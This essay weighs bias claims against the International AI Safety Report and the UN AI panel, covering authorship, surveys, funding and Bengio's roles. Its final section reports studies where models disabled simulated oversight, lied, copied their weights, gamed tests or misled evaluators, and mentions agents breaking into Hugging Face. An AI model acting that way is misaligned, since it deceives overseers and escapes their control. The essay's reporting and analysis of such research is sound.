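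In 2026 safety-focused institutes had a smaller share of the senior writing roles than of the others, if Clare isn't counted as coming from one. They supplied two of the nine lead writers, chapter leads and core writers (Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Philip Fox of the KIRA Center) and eight of the other 24 writers. In 2025 they held one of the top two roles, with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center as lead writer.

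The writing groups were much narrower geographically. Only two of the 30 writers in 2025 gave an employer based outside Europe and North America: Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing and Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In 2026 Ng was the only one. Judging by the lists of writers alone, this is a stronger complaint than the one about the safety community, though critics of alarmism rarely mention it.

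### Who left and who joined

Most of the writers changed between the two editions. Thirteen stayed, 17 left and 20 joined. Of those who left, 13 had come from universities or research institutes and two from safety-focused institutes. Of those who joined, 12 came from universities or research institutes and six from safety-focused institutes. (Nicole Wheeler, who stayed, accounts for the one government writer, because she had moved from the University of Birmingham to a British research funding agency.)

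The people who left include some of the best-known AI ethics researchers in the 2025 group. Deborah Raji studies how to audit AI systems, Emma Strubell measured the energy used to train language models, and Chinasa Okolo works on AI in developing countries. But other scholars with similar interests joined. The table shows where the prominent sceptics and ethics researchers served.

| Person | Known for | Role in 2025 | Role in 2026 |
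|---|---|---|---|
| Sayash Kapoor | Challenging inflated claims about AI | Writer | Writer |
| Arvind Narayanan | Challenging inflated claims about AI | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Alondra Nelson | Science policy and AI's social effects | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Criticising the race to build bigger models | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Deborah Raji | Audits of AI systems | Writer | None |
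| Emma Strubell | AI's energy use | Writer | None |
| Chinasa Okolo | AI in developing countries | Writer | None |
| Hoda Heidari | Fairness in machine learning | Writer | None |
| Shalaleh Rismani | Social harms and safety engineering | None | Core writer |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Philosophy and ethics of AI | None | Writer |
| Usman Gohar | Fairness in machine learning | None | Writer |
| Roel Dobbe | System safety | None | Informal reviewer |

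Carina Prunkl, the other lead writer in 2026, also comes from philosophy and AI ethics. Citing only the departures, or only the arrivals from Forethought and Apollo Research, is therefore misleading. Rismani has studied how safety engineering methods apply to the social harms of machine learning, so her work is especially relevant to Dobbe's complaint that the first edition neglected safety engineering.

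The lists show that the departures and the narrower scope went together, since the 2026 edition also has fewer writers known for their work on bias or the environment. Either change could have led to the other. Readers can't tell from the lists why anyone left, or even whether a writer turned down an invitation or never received one.

The timing is slightly more informative. The 2026 list names Privitera and Sören Mindermann, the lead writer and scientific lead in 2025, as advisers to Bengio for a planning phase from February to July 2025. The editors probably settled the scope during that phase. If they did, two people who had run the first edition were advising on what to drop from it, which makes it harder to blame the narrower scope on the newcomers from safety-focused institutes.

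The first Key Update, published by Bengio and colleagues in October 2025, had a smaller team of 18 writers, five of them from safety-focused institutes. Kapoor wasn't one of the 18, but Narayanan, Nelson and Varoquaux were senior advisers.

### Writing, advising and reviewing

Of the four sceptics who served throughout, only Kapoor helped draft both full editions. He and Narayanan are known for arguing that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In 2023, Nelson and Seth Lazar warned that a narrow group was setting the priorities of AI safety research. Nelson then agreed to advise on the field's most official publication. Bengio clearly did not shut such people out.

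But writers have much more power over the text than senior advisers. They draft the paragraphs, pick the studies and choose between "likely" and "possible", while senior advisers can only comment on the draft. The 2026 edition had 24 senior advisers, 23 of whom had also advised on the 2025 edition. None of the 24 lists a safety-focused institute as an employer. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both warn of catastrophe, as well as Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects AI's economic effects to be modest. The advisers are a varied group, but most of the best-known sceptics are advisers rather than writers, which supports the critics' case.

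Any narrowness among the authors would matter less if Kapoor had worked on the section on loss of control, but the lists of contributors don't say who wrote which section. The loss-of-control section left out several sceptical findings that the 2025 edition had included. Kapoor, Narayanan and the others may have objected and been overruled, not minded, or spent their time on other chapters. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. If Bengio did the same, readers could see how the authors answered sceptical comments and learn much more than they can from a list of names.

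The government nominees broaden the group that reads the drafts more than the group that writes them. The 2025 nominees included ministry officials, engineering professors and a Sony executive, and few of them had any obvious tie to the safety community.

Dobbe had even less power as an informal reviewer. The 2026 edition lists about 70 others, including Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. An acknowledgement shows that the writers asked for Dobbe's opinion, or at least received it, but not that they took his advice. Neither critics nor defenders should cite it as an endorsement.

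Of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition, five also employed one of its writers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Three of the five focus on safety. In 2025, only two reviewing organisations employed one of the writers. Such overlap is common in a small field, and the other 25 reviewers in 2026 included the Ada Lovelace Institute and Algorithm Audit, which study present harms. But the overlap weakens the claim that independent readers would have caught whatever the writers missed.

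The way people cite the report hides all these distinctions. The Social Science Research Council's entry for Bengio (2025) lists the senior advisers and government nominees as authors alongside the people who drafted the report. Someone who looks up the authors will find Narayanan and Nelson and may reasonably conclude that they wrote it.

### A broader panel

The UN held an open call for its panel in the autumn of 2025 rather than leaving the choice to a chair. People from over 140 countries applied. The UN's *FAQ* lists the criteria as expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees. No country could have more than two members. The 19 women and 21 men chosen came from all five of the UN's regions.

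António Guterres recommended the 40 names to the General Assembly, which voted on them as a single list. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own digital office reviewed the candidates, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The criteria are public, but the UN hasn't explained why one qualified applicant got in and another didn't. With about 65 applicants for every place, the UN had a lot of discretion, and the American complaint about transparency has some basis.

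Counting members by nationality also makes the panel look a little more global than it is. Heidari counts as Iran's member but works in Pittsburgh, and the members from Senegal and Nigeria teach at Princeton and at a Canadian university. Still, the panel has members working in Uganda, South Africa, Chile and India, which makes it far broader than either of Bengio's writing groups.

None of the panel's 40 members works mainly for a safety-focused institute, though Bengio is hard to classify because he is both a professor and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI. The members include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who wrote a textbook on AI ethics, and Sonia Livingstone, an authority on children's rights online. Seven members work for companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, whereas neither of the Safety Report's writing groups included anyone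 from a company. The most specific objection to a member concerned a company employer. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Members have to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but disclosure doesn't remove a conflict.

Only five of the 40 members had official roles in the International AI Safety Report: Bengio, Heidari, the senior advisers Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, and India's nominee, Balaraman Ravindran. The members then elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. So the group that chose Bengio knew his views, and most of its members had no institutional tie to the safety community.

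This makes the panel a useful test of the charge, though an imperfect one, because Bengio co-chaired it and it worked in a hurry. If narrow authorship explained the warnings in the International AI Safety Report, a broader group should have written something calmer. The panel left out extinction, but it was blunter than the report about loss of control. That counts against the idea that adding more kinds of people is enough to make an assessment more cautious. Specialists may even have made the report's 2026 edition more cautious, since someone who works on loss of control every day knows how weak some of the evidence is.

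### How closed is the safety community?

The critics' worry about authorship depends partly on whether members of the AI safety community talk mainly to one another. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the community is a single "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how it forms and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a university club, read a book about superintelligence, get career advice from the same network, take a job at an AI company and then post research on the community's forums. Members go on to work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence what other people think about AI.

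None of this makes the community wrong, since climate scientists also have their own conferences, journals and career paths. A community should worry people when it faces little outside criticism. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage and "perhaps, some of its strengths". Peer review by strangers is one likely loss. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues as finding a risk of "epistemic monoculture" and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it, which is a sensible remedy because it doesn't require them to leave their social circle.

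Most of the Safety Report's writers work in academia, whatever their views. More than half of the 2026 group and two thirds of the 2025 group worked at universities or research institutes. Ahmed and colleagues' description fits Forethought much better than it fits Iowa State University.

A second kind of research directly measures the split between safety and ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics, labelled each author by the terms in their papers, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Ethics researchers worked across the divide slightly more often, with 68% of their collaborations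 being with other ethics researchers, compared with 74% for safety researchers.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers are split, but some of Roytburg and Miller's figures overstate the division. They report that the best-connected 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps, which they take as a sign that the link depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%. They also found that 17% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, a modest gap. And 51% of the authors in their network had used terms from both fields, so the largest group belongs wholly to neither camp.

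Roytburg and Miller also write that international reports on AI safety have focused on technical control and existential risk while "largely neglecting" bias and fairness. They cite the 2025 edition, which has an eight-page section on bias. The charge fits the 2026 edition much better, but that had not yet come out. The 2025 writing group was an unusual example of what they recommend, because it put Raji and Strubell on the same team as Mindermann and Garfinkel. If such teams are as rare as their data suggest, the loss of several ethics researchers between editions matters more than their number alone would suggest, even though Kasirzadeh, Rismani and Gohar joined.

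### What do other AI researchers think?

The authors could also be unrepresentative if most AI researchers don't share their concerns. Two large surveys seem to have opposite results on this question.

One is the survey from which Bengio took his 5% figure, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. One version of the question asked about permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer among the 1,321 people who got this version was 16%, far above the median, because a minority gave very large numbers.

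The other survey is larger and more recent. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5% who named hype. Another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

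The surveys don't contradict each other, because they asked different questions. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not", but a question about a single greatest worry can't establish that. The 3% also leaves out some of the risks that the reports call severe. For example, someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a pathogen would probably have been counted under malicious use.

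Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they could predict the future, and point out that an organisation concerned with existential risk ran it. Scientific American made a similar complaint in its headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace replies in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that her invitations didn't mention risk, that she paid people to take part so that the uninterested would answer too, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She puts the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey at 4%, while they give 7.6%. Both figures are based on the same 99,516 invitations, but the 7.6% counts everyone who opened the survey, while the 4% counts only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed.

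Grace's best evidence is that researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that activists inflated the result. But it also suggests that the 5% isn't worth much as a forecast, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same round number as everybody else. Grace agrees that the estimates aren't very reliable, and says they are useful because they show that AI researchers don't all dismiss the danger.

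The answer depends heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the average answer before the event was about 50%. People who make a career of the subject are presumably even less typical than people who attend an event on it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the same limitation as a check on the reports. It gathered judgements from 272 experts, but they needed experience or publications in AI risk or governance to qualify, and its co-authors include Casper and Ben Bucknall, who also wrote for the 2026 edition.

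Smaller surveys suggest that most of the field is neither complacent nor terrified. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists (response rate 8%) in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. They also cite a survey of 475 members of an AI society, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Opinion may have grown gloomier since. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (November 2026), 33% of AI practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of experts in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025. The two samples differ, so this doesn't prove a trend. But the big surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers might answer differently after a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

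The surveys make it likely that the writers of the International AI Safety Report are more preoccupied with severe risk than the average AI researcher. At most 7% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents put extinction or control first, while safety-focused institutes employed between a fifth and a third of the writers. This is a less serious flaw in a report on frontier risks than it would be in an opinion poll, because such a report needs specialists, just as a government would commission a study of earthquakes from seismologists rather than a random sample of geologists. But seismologists can correct shared mistakes by checking their forecasts against thousands of past earthquakes. Researchers who study the loss of control of advanced AI have no such record, so they have a greater need for colleagues who disagree with them.

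Nobody seems to have published a poll of the 33 writers. Asking them anonymously how likely they think a catastrophe is would take an afternoon and provide better evidence than any table of their employers.

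## Do funders, hosts or the chair's own views bias the reports?

The British government pays for the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, its chair, also leads a non-profit that stands to gain when governments worry about uncontrollable AI. He has publicly called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. These are good reasons to look for bias, but showing bias requires connecting them to something in the text.

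### Who pays and who hosts

Bengio and colleagues list 14 people as the secretariat of the 2026 edition, nine from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila. Some British money also goes through Mila. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UK government gave notice in April 2025 that it would give Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. Its first stated reason was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". Kahl, who writes a newsletter on governance, sees a practical motive, since Bengio needed staff under him and Mila could hire them.

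British law required officials to assess conflicts of interest before awarding the contract, and they did. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary of it, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed, so the public doesn't know what it covered.

The government's interests conflict. Its AI Security Institute would matter less if ministers stopped worrying about severe risks, but ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain, which gives them a reason to prefer a calm report.

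The best evidence that the host influenced the report is a coincidence of dates. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Planning for the 2026 edition began that same month, and that edition dropped bias as a topic. Bengio had authority over the scope and gave other reasons for narrowing it, so the dates prove little. He could clear up the matter by publishing a record of the "extensive consultation" that he says preceded the change. If the government did influence the scope, it reduced the coverage of present harms and did not strengthen the claims about catastrophe.

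The UN Panel is funded by Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which spends part of the fortune of eBay's founder. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel named these donors without giving amounts or conditions. They also find it awkward that a panel worried about AI power being concentrated in a few rich countries depends on three rich countries and a technology fortune. They say that none of this is evidence of capture.

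Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter what the panel publishes. Formally they can't, since the UN says that the findings don't need its review or approval and that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. Criticism of where the secretariat sits is more justified. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that member states were unwilling to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and looked to a wider group of UN agencies. The head of that office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other agencies. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall because the office has its own policy mandate.

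(The critics have ties too. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both. It would be hard to find anyone who knows this field well and has no connection to anyone in it.)

### Bengio's other roles

Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN Panel. He also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, which is developing "Scientist AI", a system that would make predictions instead of pursuing goals. The system could also monitor AI agents built by others. Mila's chief executive sits on LawZero's board with him.

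In July 2025 Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on keeping AI under human control. The Government of Canada (2025), a partner in the project, named him as one of four advisers. By February 2026 the fund was supporting 60 research projects, including one he leads at LawZero.

LawZero has disclosed its main backers over time, but not the British grant. Kahl takes the amount of that grant from an answer in the House of Lords.

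| When | Who | What LawZero received |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Donations to get it started |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | A grant that took the total raised above US$35 million |
| By February 2026 | Alignment Project | Up to £697,756 over 21 months |
| July 2026 | Nvidia | Computing resources |
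| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million |

The last commitment is several times the total LawZero had raised by August 2025. LawZero (2026) includes the words "up to", which BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) leaves out. Germany now backs both LawZero and the UN Panel.

Fortune (2026) describes two of the donors, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), as "existential-risk funders". That label doesn't fit every donor. The Gates Foundation mostly funds health and development, and the head of Nvidia calls the risks of AI overblown.

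### What he has signed

Bengio has signed three well-known statements about advanced AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the best public model. In May 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction that his own report later quoted. In October 2025 he joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

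The British government appointed him after the first two, so it knew what he thought. The third is more awkward because he signed it while his team was preparing the 2026 edition. That report may not recommend policies, and a ban is about as strong a policy as anyone could recommend. He broke no rule, because the restriction applies only to the report's text. But someone who opposes a ban could reasonably be uneasy that he had the final say on how the report described the danger.

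The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, organised the first and third statements and is one of LawZero's donors. The chair signed the first statement more than two years before LawZero existed, so the donation is more likely a result of their shared views than the reason he signed.

In January 2026, however, he told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. This counts against the charge that he is trying to frighten people, though the solution he had in mind was his own organisation's.

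### Ties to the companies' funders

On 25 September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation into the UN Panel. Nafeez Ahmed's central allegation, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026), is that the panel has "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", namely OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", which could mean either a failure or interests that members declared and the UN dealt with. Kahl, writing two months later, says that the UN assessed declarations of interests before it nominated anyone and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. If so, the UN would have known about some conflicts from the start, and admitting that they exist would be no scandal. The headline alone therefore doesn't show that any particular member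 acted improperly.

Some backers of LawZero, the non-profit led by the panel's co-chair, have also put money into AI companies. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. Open Philanthropy itself gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017.

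Whether that would bias the panel, and in which direction, depends on what the donors want. An investor makes money if Anthropic becomes more valuable, while a grant-maker doesn't. An investor might like an assessment that describes AI as enormously powerful, but probably not one that leads governments to restrict it. A donor who fears extinction might welcome restrictions even at a cost to the company. Tallinn is both an investor and a donor, and nobody can tell from a list of payments what he wants.

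The panel showed little sign of favouring OpenAI that week. Four days before the article appeared, it released its first thematic brief, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the immediate lesson as a neglect of basic cybersecurity. A panel trying to please OpenAI's funders would have chosen a different subject. The brief is much weaker evidence against the other suspicion, that the panel shares the outlook of donors who fear losing control of AI.

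In September and October 2023, Politico published articles about the philanthropic funding behind AI advisers in London and Washington. The Washington article reported that Open Philanthropy helped pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. Congressional offices have long accepted fellows with outside salaries, which are evidence of a donor's access but not of bad advice. Both articles came out before the Bletchley summit, so they covered politicians' advisers rather than any international assessment. They remain relevant mainly because Open Philanthropy later supported LawZero.

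### An interest, an opinion and an outlook

People who call Bengio biased may mean any of three things. One is that he or his organisation, LawZero, has a financial interest in what the reports conclude. LawZero plainly does. Its home page calls the current approach to building frontier AI "dangerously flawed" and offers Scientist AI as the replacement. If the assessments concluded that ordinary training was safe enough, governments would have much less reason to pay for an alternative.

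This interest is more institutional than personal. The British grant, for example, goes to LawZero rather than to Bengio, and a computer scientist of his standing could earn far more at an AI company. But people can care at least as much about the survival of an organisation they founded as about their salary.

The interest is also recent. LawZero launched five months after the 2025 edition came out, so its finances are unlikely to explain anything in that edition, but they could have affected the 2026 edition and the UN Panel's work. The clearest case is the September brief, which warns that "current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own". That is very close to the premise on which Bengio founded LawZero, and the brief came out five days after Canada and Germany announced their funding. The brief can't have caused the announcement, and the two governments had been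 discussing cooperation since at least February, when the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for it. Still, future funders will be able to read the brief, and the press release about it quotes Bengio first.

The second possible meaning is that Bengio had made up his mind beforehand. He had, but so has everyone else qualified for the job. As chair, LeCun would have started from the opinion that current AI is no threat. Somebody with no opinion about AI risk after decades in the field would be an odd choice. A strong opinion becomes a problem when one person has the final say, as Bengio does on the International AI Safety Report. On the UN Panel he shares the chair with Ressa, though she isn't a computer scientist and doesn't seem any less worried than he is.

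A shared outlook is harder to detect than a financial stake or a lack of differing opinions. A group with no financial stake and a range of opinions can still take for granted, for example, that "loss of control" is the natural heading for a chapter. People don't declare an assumption on a disclosure form when everyone they work with shares it.

### Which safeguards exist

A safeguard against one of these problems may do nothing about another. Readers would not learn Bengio's assumptions from a disclosure of his finances, and he can't get rid of his opinions by recusing himself.

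| Safeguard | Most useful against | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Financial interests | The 2026 edition prints employers but no declarations of interests | Members must disclose interests to the UN, which hasn't published them |
| Recusal | Financial interests | The 2026 edition describes no procedure | Agreed where necessary, according to Kahl, with no public record |
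| Balanced membership | Strong opinions | The chair chooses the writers, who include a few sceptics | An open call, with rules on region, sex and discipline |
| Recorded dissent | Strong opinions | Government nominees could have objections noted under the 2024 rules | A general statement that no member endorses every point |
| Published review comments | Shared outlooks | None | None |

The UN Panel has a better process for choosing its members than the International AI Safety Report, and handles conflicts of interest somewhat better. The report has the better rule on dissent, but it gives the right to dissent to government nominees, not to the scientists who might disagree with Bengio about the evidence. Neither publishes its review comments.

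Both bodies disclose Bengio's affiliation with LawZero. The 2026 edition lists it beside his name at the front, and the UN mentions it in his biography. But these disclosures don't show who funds LawZero or when Bengio recuses himself.

Other scientific bodies differ widely in how they disclose experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues explain that the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN Panel's secrecy is therefore less unusual than its critics imply. It differs more from the IPCC in its rulemaking. The IPCC's member governments settled its rules on conflicts of interest, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the resolution that founded the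 UN Panel didn't even set out a process for deciding its rules of procedure.

Tucker and colleagues prefer the European model, together with a standing committee and rules on recusal. They are right to favour publication, because under confidential disclosure the public has to trust the UN's judgement about which interests matter. The Byline Times headline shows what can happen when people lose that trust. If the UN had published a searchable list in February, most of what the story reported would already have been public by September.

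Kahl points out that the government only partly answered the House of Lords' questions about the Alignment Project. The Lords asked what role the project's advisers had in funding decisions, what interests they had declared, when they had stepped aside, and how much LawZero got. The government replied that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions" and gave the amount, but it did not address declarations or recusals.

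The separation is a real safeguard, but the advisers also "guide the direction and research focus" of the programme. Somebody who helps decide what kind of research to fund can favour his own project without seeing the applications. The programme opened its first call for applications on the day it announced the board, so Bengio could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted him earlier, which Kahl doesn't claim. He complains that the contract with Mila, the grant to LawZero and the seat on the board may each have passed a proper check without anyone looking at all three together. One public page listing Bengio's roles, his organisations' funders and the decisions he stayed out of would mostly fix this.

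### The companies in the room

The 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition ranged from the leading developers to small firms such as Digital Umuganda. Their financial interest is more direct than LawZero's, since a sentence about the dangers of an OpenAI model can cost OpenAI money. They would probably push for milder wording about accidents and misuse, and for less enthusiasm about strict safeguards. Critics who say that philanthropists made the reports alarmist should also consider this opposing pressure.

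Some of the pressure may go the other way, since companies can also gain from looking powerful or from warnings about open models. The companies' comments would show what they asked for and whether the writers agreed, but those comments aren't public either.

Company employees serve on the UN Panel as members, not just as reviewers. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a stricter design, with no members with direct ties to industry or government on the main committee and at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. The UN chose to include industry experts on the panel itself. All members serve in a personal capacity, but Barral still works for a company whose products the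 panel assesses. By ordinary conflict-of-interest standards, that is at least as serious as a grant from someone who once invested in Anthropic.

### Is the chair's influence visible?

Tucker and colleagues come close to alleging bias. They write that the UN Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members, and that without an explanation of how the panel ranked its topics, nobody can tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or those members' interests. This is a better-supported version of Salvaggio's suspicion about the definition of AI because it doesn't rely on guessing a motive. It also concerns the panel's process, and the panel could answer it by explaining the ranking.

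The International AI Safety Report is less alarming than what Bengio says when he speaks for himself, even though he had the final say over it. He launched LawZero in response to what the organisation called evidence that today's models were "developing dangerous capabilities and behaviours". Eight months later, the report's 2026 edition found only "early signs" of the abilities needed for loss of control. He has quoted a 5% median estimate of an extinction-level outcome, which the report left out. He also supports a ban that the report's executive summary doesn't mention among its findings. Another chair might still have produced a calmer report, and the sceptical findings that disappeared between the two editions are a reason to wonder about that.

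The UN Panel has moved the other way since July. Its September brief finally defines loss of control, as any case where people can't "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. This definition is far easier to meet than the 2026 edition's, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. If people can stop an AI system nine times out of ten, they can't stop it reliably, yet regaining control might take little effort. Bengio presided over both definitions within eight months, so his opinions alone can't explain the difference. But the shared chair and the different definitions weaken any claim that the two bodies independently confirm that loss of control is a serious risk.

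## How strong was the evidence for the severe risks when the reports were written?

Bengio and colleagues admitted in the 2026 edition that the evidence for the risks it covered was "uneven". They thought the data on fake media and cybersecurity were robust. For risks that depend on future abilities, they had to rely on "modelling exercises, laboratory studies under controlled conditions, and theoretical analysis". Critics mean something close to this when they call those risks speculative.

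However, people use "speculative" for events that have never happened, for events that are unlikely, and for claims whose supporting arguments include unchecked steps. Nobody has ever observed a huge asteroid impact, for example, and the chance of one in any given year is tiny, but astronomers can estimate that chance from thousands of smaller impacts. Only the unchecked steps bear on whether a report is alarmist, because a report can describe a rare or unprecedented event accurately.

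When the 2026 edition came out, loss of control was far more speculative than biological misuse, judging by how much of each scenario was unverified. States had already built biological weapons, so the main open question was how much AI would help others build them. Nobody had yet seen a loss of control or an AI system capable of causing one.

### What the writers had to go on

The table sorts the main evidence in the 2026 edition's sections on the two risks, which covers work published before December 2025.

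| Kind of evidence | Loss of control | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Observed incidents | A chatbot that threatened a user | No attack made with AI's help |
| Independent tests | Models misled testers and switched off simulated oversight, but failed at key steps in copying themselves | A model beat most virologists at troubleshooting questions, while an early trial found little or no benefit to people planning an attack |
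| Company evaluations | Models recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them | One trial found substantial help for users, and three companies couldn't rule out that their models would help novices |
| Trends and forecasts | The length of task that AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019 | Scores on relevant tests were rising, but there was no forecast of an attack |
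| Theory | Reasons why training might produce unintended goals | Accounts of the stages of making a weapon and of how hard the skills are to learn |

Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 loss-of-control experiment by Meinke and colleagues four times. In it, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and made false statements about it. One model also copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. The experiment showed that models could already combine such steps, but because of the "at all costs" instruction, it couldn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

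Another experiment avoids that problem, because nobody asked the AI to be ruthless. Researchers trained AI systems using people's feedback on their answers, which is a normal way to train a chatbot. The systems became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers didn't become more accurate. This is good evidence that ordinary training can reward something its designers didn't want, but poor evidence that a system would resist being switched off, which would take much more planning and a different kind of goal.

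A simpler study shows how a system can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded getting the coin and going to that spot equally, and the agent had learned to go to the spot. The mechanism is real, but this failure in a video game isn't dangerous, and the study can't show which goals a much more capable system would learn.

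Each experiment supports part of the case for worrying about loss of control, but none tests the whole case, which would require a system that had the abilities, tended to misuse them and had enough access to do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that there is "insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether current behaviour would develop that far. They also list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps, meaning that researchers hadn't worked out in detail how a loss of control would happen. Critics who call this risk speculative are therefore right about the evidence, as the writers themselves acknowledged.

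### From exam answers to laboratory work

The evidence on biological weapons had a different weakness. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts on a test that Götting and colleagues designed, which covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures in virology. The test measures knowledge, including some practical knowledge that people normally gain only by working in a lab. But a person with good advice can still lack equipment, materials or manual skill, and some experts thought these barriers would stop most novices.

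Uplift studies try to measure how much AI helps people by giving one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then comparing how well they do. For legal and safety reasons, researchers usually set harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. By late 2025 the results conflicted. Early trials by RAND, an American research organisation, and by OpenAI found small or no effects, which were generally not statistically significant. A later trial by Anthropic found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially.

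The early trials are poor evidence about the models of 2025 because they were small, used weaker models, and may have had unrepresentative participants. The later trial was a single study by the company that made the model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged both problems, describing the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed" and calling for larger studies.

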